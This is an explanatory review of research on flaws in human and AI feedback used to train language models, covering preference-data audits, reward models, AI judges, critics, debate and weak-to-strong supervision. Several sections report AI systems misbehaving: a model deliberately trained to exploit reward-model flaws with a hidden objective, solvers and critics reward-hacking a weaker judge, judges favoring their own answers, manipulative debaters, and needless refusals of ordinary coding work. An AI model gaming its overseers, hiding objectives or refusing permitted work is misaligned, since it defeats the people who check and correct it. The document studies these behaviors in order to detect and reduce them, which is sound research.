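In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a more statistical method. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe these differences with 32 features, only about four of which apply to a typical comparison. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. The table gives some results from the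 seven datasets they studied.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
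| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Raters for hh-rlhf preferred a model to refuse unethical requests, while voters on Chatbot Arena overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over correct refusals. Developers commonly mix the two datasets and so train on contradictory judgments. According to Movva and colleagues, the Inverse Constitutional AI method did not detect the voters' dislike of refusals.

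To measure the harm, the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy at picking the safe answer rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, on a test where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other tests didn't change detectably. The correction also moved 16 of 30 chat models in the site's ranking by at least 50 rating points. Reversing the votes replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers', which is easy to defend for dangerous requests but less so for sexual roleplay, which voters also favored.

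When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the users' questions. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Although the raters had made no mistake, a reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about it.

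This kind of audit can't show what raters think of a view if both answers in every comparison take that view. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because their way of representing text probably doesn't capture whether an answer is right. Their method would therefore be poor at finding raters who reward falsehoods. The features it found accounted for about two-thirds of what a reward model could learn about raters' choices, so the remaining third may include other biases.

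### What the reward model learned

A reward model may fail to learn some of the preferences in its training data, and it may learn others that the raters never had. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) proposed three measures for checking this. They tested these on the 160,800 comparisons in hh-rlhf and a small open reward model trained partly on that dataset, which they compared with an earlier version not yet trained on hh-rlhf. GPT-4 labeled the answers for 19 features. The dataset's creators wanted to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone.

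**Feature imprint** is the number of points a feature adds to an answer's score when the other labeled features stay the same. The researchers estimated it with a regression:

r(t) = α + Σ β_f · t_f + error

Here r(t) is the score of answer t, and t_f is 1 if the answer has feature f and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline α differs from prompt to prompt, and β_f is the imprint of feature f. Training on hh-rlhf raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the reward model still gave extra points for eloquence.

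**Alignment resistance** is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the answer the rater rejected higher. It fell from 43% to 26% with training. The table divides the comparisons by which answer the reward model scored higher before and after training.

| Before training on hh-rlhf | After | Share of comparisons | How often GPT-4 sided with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the rater | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
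| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last column covers only comparisons where GPT-4 rated one answer more helpful or more harmless than the other, which excludes 73% of the dataset.

The raters may be wrong in cases of "resistance", even though the name suggests a fault in the reward model. Where the reward model disagreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4 also disagreed with them about two-thirds of the time. A reward model with no resistance would have copied all of the raters' mistakes. However, Revel and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 and the reward model interpret helpfulness and harmlessness in similar ways, so GPT-4 may not be a fully independent judge. A person would have to read the disputed comparisons to find out whether the raters were right.

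**Alignment robustness** is how well the reward model keeps agreeing with raters when the style of the answers changes but the meaning doesn't. The researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the comparisons, and agreement fell by three percentage points, to 71%. Only changes in how positive the answers sounded had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

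### Changing one feature at a time

Feature imprint compares answers that differ in many ways, so a reward for one feature can look like a reward for another. Suppose a reward model gives one point for accuracy and nothing for a confident tone. If 80% of confident answers but only 40% of hedged ones are accurate, confident answers will score 0.4 points higher on average. An auditor without reliable labels for accuracy would report a bias toward confidence that doesn't exist.

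A paired-answer test avoids this by scoring the same answer with and without the feature. In the example, adding a hedge would leave the score unchanged, showing the auditor that tone didn't matter. Fein and colleagues ran such a test by adding a phrase of doubt to otherwise identical answers, and the scores changed.

Pairs are harder to construct for sycophancy because turning a correction into an agreement changes whether the answer is true, and usually changes its tone and length. Shapira and colleagues' measurement of reward tilt had the same problem. If a language model writes the second version, it may also add its own phrasing habits. An auditor can reduce this second problem by having the model rewrite both versions, so that the habits appear in each.

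The auditor also has to know which feature to change. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked for candidates inside a 7-billion-parameter preference model by finding the internal features that most raised or lowered its score. An auditor could then use paired answers to check whether a suspicious feature affects the score.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

A chat model can pick up goals that no single reward explains, so auditors also need to examine the trained model. Researchers can test how well auditors do this with an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

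The researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit its overseers' errors. They taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited flaws it had only read about, apparently because it had learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but outsiders who can only chat with a commercial model have the same limited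 access as the fourth team.

Real audits are probably harder. The training data in the game included documents describing the reward models' supposed flaws, and an accidental error wouldn't usually leave such a clear explanation. Real auditors also don't know whether there is anything to find.

AI agents have done less well at the same game. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that a single agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

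An audit with a 42% success rate gives only modest reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower that chance to about 13%.

### Tracing a behavior to its cause

Anthropic found bad behavior by searching 141,006 test runs, but finding a behavior doesn't show which decision by an overseer produced it. To trace the behavior convincingly to a particular training signal, auditors need evidence that it is concentrated where the signal applied, that the signal scores it higher than the alternatives, and that it becomes less common when engineers retrain the model without the signal.

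Each piece of evidence rules out a different mistake. If a behavior is concentrated in one setting, something else about that setting, such as its system prompt, may be responsible. A higher score for the behavior points to the signal, but doesn't show that the signal caused it, because a reward can't amplify a behavior the model never tries. Retraining without the signal tests the cause directly. Two training runs can differ by chance, so engineers should also retrain with the signal and compare the results.

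OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's goblins is good by this standard but incomplete, because it lacks the retraining test. Movva and colleagues had all three kinds of evidence for the reward model they trained on Chatbot Arena votes, but they didn't test whether the correction would make a chat model safer. When OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on safety research, it had not found the exact cause.

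A signal can also be responsible for a behavior even if the trace looks weak, because the behavior can spread beyond the cases where the reward applied. The model in Anthropic's auditing game, for example, exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded. Removing a signal can also have a misleadingly small effect if another signal encourages the same behavior. Suppose two rewards each favor agreement as strongly as the raters did in the earlier 60% example. At β = 5, a model that initially agreed with a false belief 30% of the time would agree 96% of the time after training. Removing one reward would lower this only to 76%, even though that reward alone could raise agreement from 30% to 76%. Removing both would return it to 30%.

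### Outside review of the developer

Developers also judge how dangerous their models are and whether the models need stricter safeguards. A mistaken judgment doesn't change what a model has learned, but it may leave the model with too little oversight. As part of this, developers assess how much AI is speeding up their own research, since faster progress leaves less time to test each new model.

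METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic's August 2026 report dealt with this speed-up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The public report described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate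 for the central estimate but omitted how close it was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

In its review that May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and in an updated review METR pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

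METR had much more information for the November assessment. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline its requests for data. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

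The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details might speed up the progress METR was worried about. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them secret, and readers can't tell how much each reason influenced the redactions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

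A review without redactions isn't necessarily better. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who work only from a developer's own account can find weak arguments in it but have little chance of noticing evidence the developer overlooked or left out.

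Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants the US Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence without publishing it. Those who see it might still disagree about what it means, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to weigh it.

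## Whether AI judges and other kinds of feedback remove the errors

Audits look for mistakes people have already made. Several other proposals would have people make fewer judgments, get help with each one, or answer a different question.

### Written principles in place of raters

Anthropic tried using an AI judge in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to criticize and revise its own answers, so nobody had to label answers as harmful. The researchers hoped to supervise more answers with less human work, make the rules easier to see, avoid collecting new labels whenever the rules changed, and get fewer evasive replies than their earlier assistant gave.

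The method only partly replaced human feedback, and people still chose the principles, which can have the same gaps and conflicts as other written rules. The die-roll experiments showed that people are sometimes more likely than models to refuse a bad instruction, so a bad principle may even do more harm without human raters.

### What AI judges favor

Developers now widely use language models to score and compare answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight such judges and found that the more accurate ones were less biased. When they swapped the order of two answers, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. A measure of bias toward padded answers was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

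Engineers can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison both ways. It is harder to correct a judge's preference for its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

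self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the model ranks its answer third and the others rank it fifth, the self-preference is 2. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, and the bias appeared with or without a scoring guide. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated conversations with patients.

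The eight models can't all have ranked their own answers correctly. Ranks from one to eight average 4.5, so correct self-rankings would also average 4.5. A gap of 1.22 places implies that the models put their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

A model might favor its own answer because the wording is familiar, or because it judges the answer using the same medical assumptions it used to write it. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will describe it as safe in its answer and then mark the answer as accurate. Rankings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers didn't reduce self-preference, which was slightly weaker when the judges could see the names.

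### Whether judges inherit raters' biases

Reward models clearly can inherit bias from people, as Movva and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena votes showed.

The evidence is less clear for chat models that act as judges. Their preference for long answers could come from human ratings, pretraining text or other AI judges. Their preference for their own answers is unlikely to be simply copied from raters, because each model favors a different set of answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another bias that people don't seem to share. AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not. Using several AI judges or reversing the order of answers doesn't remove this bias. Researchers could measure what a judge learns from raters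 by giving a model the same comparisons before and after it trains on human ratings.

Human bias can also enter when developers choose a judge. Yang, Hou and Yang measured accuracy with four tests, one of which was agreement with Chatbot Arena votes. Those voters favored overly long answers and answers that validated the user. A judge that didn't favor such answers would look less accurate on this test, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring judge might be picking the one most like the voters.

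### Judges with the same blind spots

Having a different model act as judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

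Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement. An older measure that Goel and colleagues build on does this as follows:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

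Suppose a judge and the model it checks are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions, and the judge would share only 10% of the model's mistakes. If their mistakes are correlated, with k = 0.5, they agree on 91% of questions and the judge shares 55% of the model's mistakes, which makes it a much less useful check even though its accuracy is the same.

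Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. The researchers don't know why. The tests were multiple-choice, so the pattern may differ for longer work.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a jury of AI judges can improve accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Yang, Hou and Yang found that asking one judge repeatedly also helped little, because its errors were correlated across attempts (0.66 to 0.97).

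### Critics that help raters

An AI critic points out possible faults and leaves the decision to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the contractors would rank highly. Knowing about a bug in advance helped contractors agree on which critiques were good, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

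CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. But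 it shows that raters had missed serious faults.

CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. Contractors using CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it.

These false alarms can cause more mistakes than the critic prevents. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 16 of them along with 20 sound programs. A rater who believes every flag makes 24 mistakes, compared with 20 for a rater who approves everything. A rater who checks the flags and dismisses 15 of the false ones makes nine.

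McAleese and colleagues didn't train a chat model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so they don't know whether such a model would behave better. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. The contractors who ranked critiques could also pass their tastes on to the critic, for example if they preferred critiques that sounded expert. The inserted bugs limit this risk, because contractors know at least one thing a good critique should mention.

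People seem more likely to rely too much on AI help when they hear only one side and can't easily check it. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who consulted a single AI advisor became more confident, much as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did, but their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The law students who benefited from AI help could check the cited documents.

### Debate between models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 having two models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

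Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In later experiments, debate worked better than a single advisor when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setup, debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps when the model criticizing an answer is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

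Debate helped Carro and colleagues' human judges, but AI judges did not reliably benefit from debates on the same subjects.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions, so debate could not help much.

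The researchers also gave some AI judges a false belief about the subject through the system prompt. In this condition, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These judges may partly have been playing the role they were given. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results with judges who had mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges imitating people with these beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

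Biases in how people respond to an argument may be harder for debate to correct than false beliefs. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved judgments toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Switching which side used the manipulative style would therefore change a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points.

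The effect of manipulation in general may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models and moved none the other way. No style of manipulation had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

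People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%). But there were only four stories, and the sides spoke in the same order in every debate about a given story, so two of the stories may simply have been easier.

A judge's consistent errors are especially dangerous in a debate because the debaters influence which questions the judge answers. Suppose a person gets 99% of small factual questions right but is always wrong about the same 1%. This would rarely matter if the questions came up at random, but a dishonest debater who could steer the argument to a question the person gets wrong would win every time. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses changes to the rules of debate that might partly protect against such errors.

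### Training models to debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could stop a model from learning to exploit a weaker judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether it was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

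The researchers knew the correct answers, but in ordinary training and debate they used them only to measure the results. In ordinary training, the judge's scores kept rising after the solutions started getting worse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training, and fell much less afterward. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The smaller decline may matter more than the higher peak, since a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

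At first, the critic in these debates learned to write longer and longer objections, which the judge favored, and soon won almost every debate. The engineers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short limit can also cut off a useful explanation. They could do this because they knew the judge favored length and could count words, but a bias toward confident or flattering arguments would be harder to limit.

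### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may eventually have to train models that know more than they do. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model often did better than the small one, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

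Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Smaller supervisor | 79.2% |
| Larger model after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model after training on correct labels | 86.3% |

The larger model can do better than its supervisor because it already has knowledge the supervisor lacks. It is also less likely to copy random mistakes than consistent ones. If a supervisor labels every confident answer as true, the larger model can learn that rule as easily as a correct one.

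Goel and colleagues measured how often the larger model overcame bad supervision. They used questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model answered about 72% of these questions correctly. It may have learned some of its remaining mistakes from the supervisor.

The larger model improved more when its mistakes initially differed from the supervisor's. This is a reason for caution about human supervisors, because models learn from human-written text and may already share people's misconceptions. Human labels would then reinforce a mistake that the model might otherwise have overcome.

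### Saying what is forbidden

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. According to Cheng, the better answer depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities at once, so models learn simple substitutes such as agreeing with the user. A prohibition either applies or doesn't, and someone can check it without weighing everything else. Each prohibition rules out some answers, and Cheng argues that with enough of them, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable.

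Cheng presents no new experiments but cites methods that train models by penalizing bad answers. One matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These problems have known answers, so the result doesn't test whether prohibitions pass on less human bias. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly with written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. But the Claude models they tested were also sycophantic.

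Asking raters about faults could still remove some errors. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false claim, 35 because agreeing seems kind and 25 because they believe the claim. If the developer instead asks whether the answer contains a false statement, the 35 can say yes without deciding what is kind. Together with the 40 who didn't prefer that answer, 75 raters now give the right response. The other 25 still get it wrong, and would also mark a correct answer as false. If all 60 had believed the claim, the new question would not have removed any errors.

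Asking evaluators about specific faults doesn't eliminate other biases either. In Hosking and colleagues' study, an assertive tone misled crowd workers even though they were marking particular kinds of error. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges favored their own answers even when scoring against lists of yes-or-no criteria.

Cheng doesn't discuss a more basic difficulty, which is that a prohibition can itself be wrong. Cheng considers it an advantage that a new prohibition never allows an answer that an earlier one ruled out. But this also means that adding prohibitions can't repair a bad one, so someone has to find and remove it. Small errors can also add up. If each of 100 prohibitions independently excluded a random 1% of good answers, only about 37% of good answers would satisfy them all.

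Cheng also assumes that prohibitions don't conflict and that they mean the same thing in every context. The refusals to write "unsafe" Rust code showed that neither assumption is reliable.

A model could also obey most prohibitions by refusing to answer. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not be enough to teach helpfulness, creativity or an appropriate tone, and would use preferences for those. Raters would therefore still compare answers for helpfulness, and they could mistake agreement for help.
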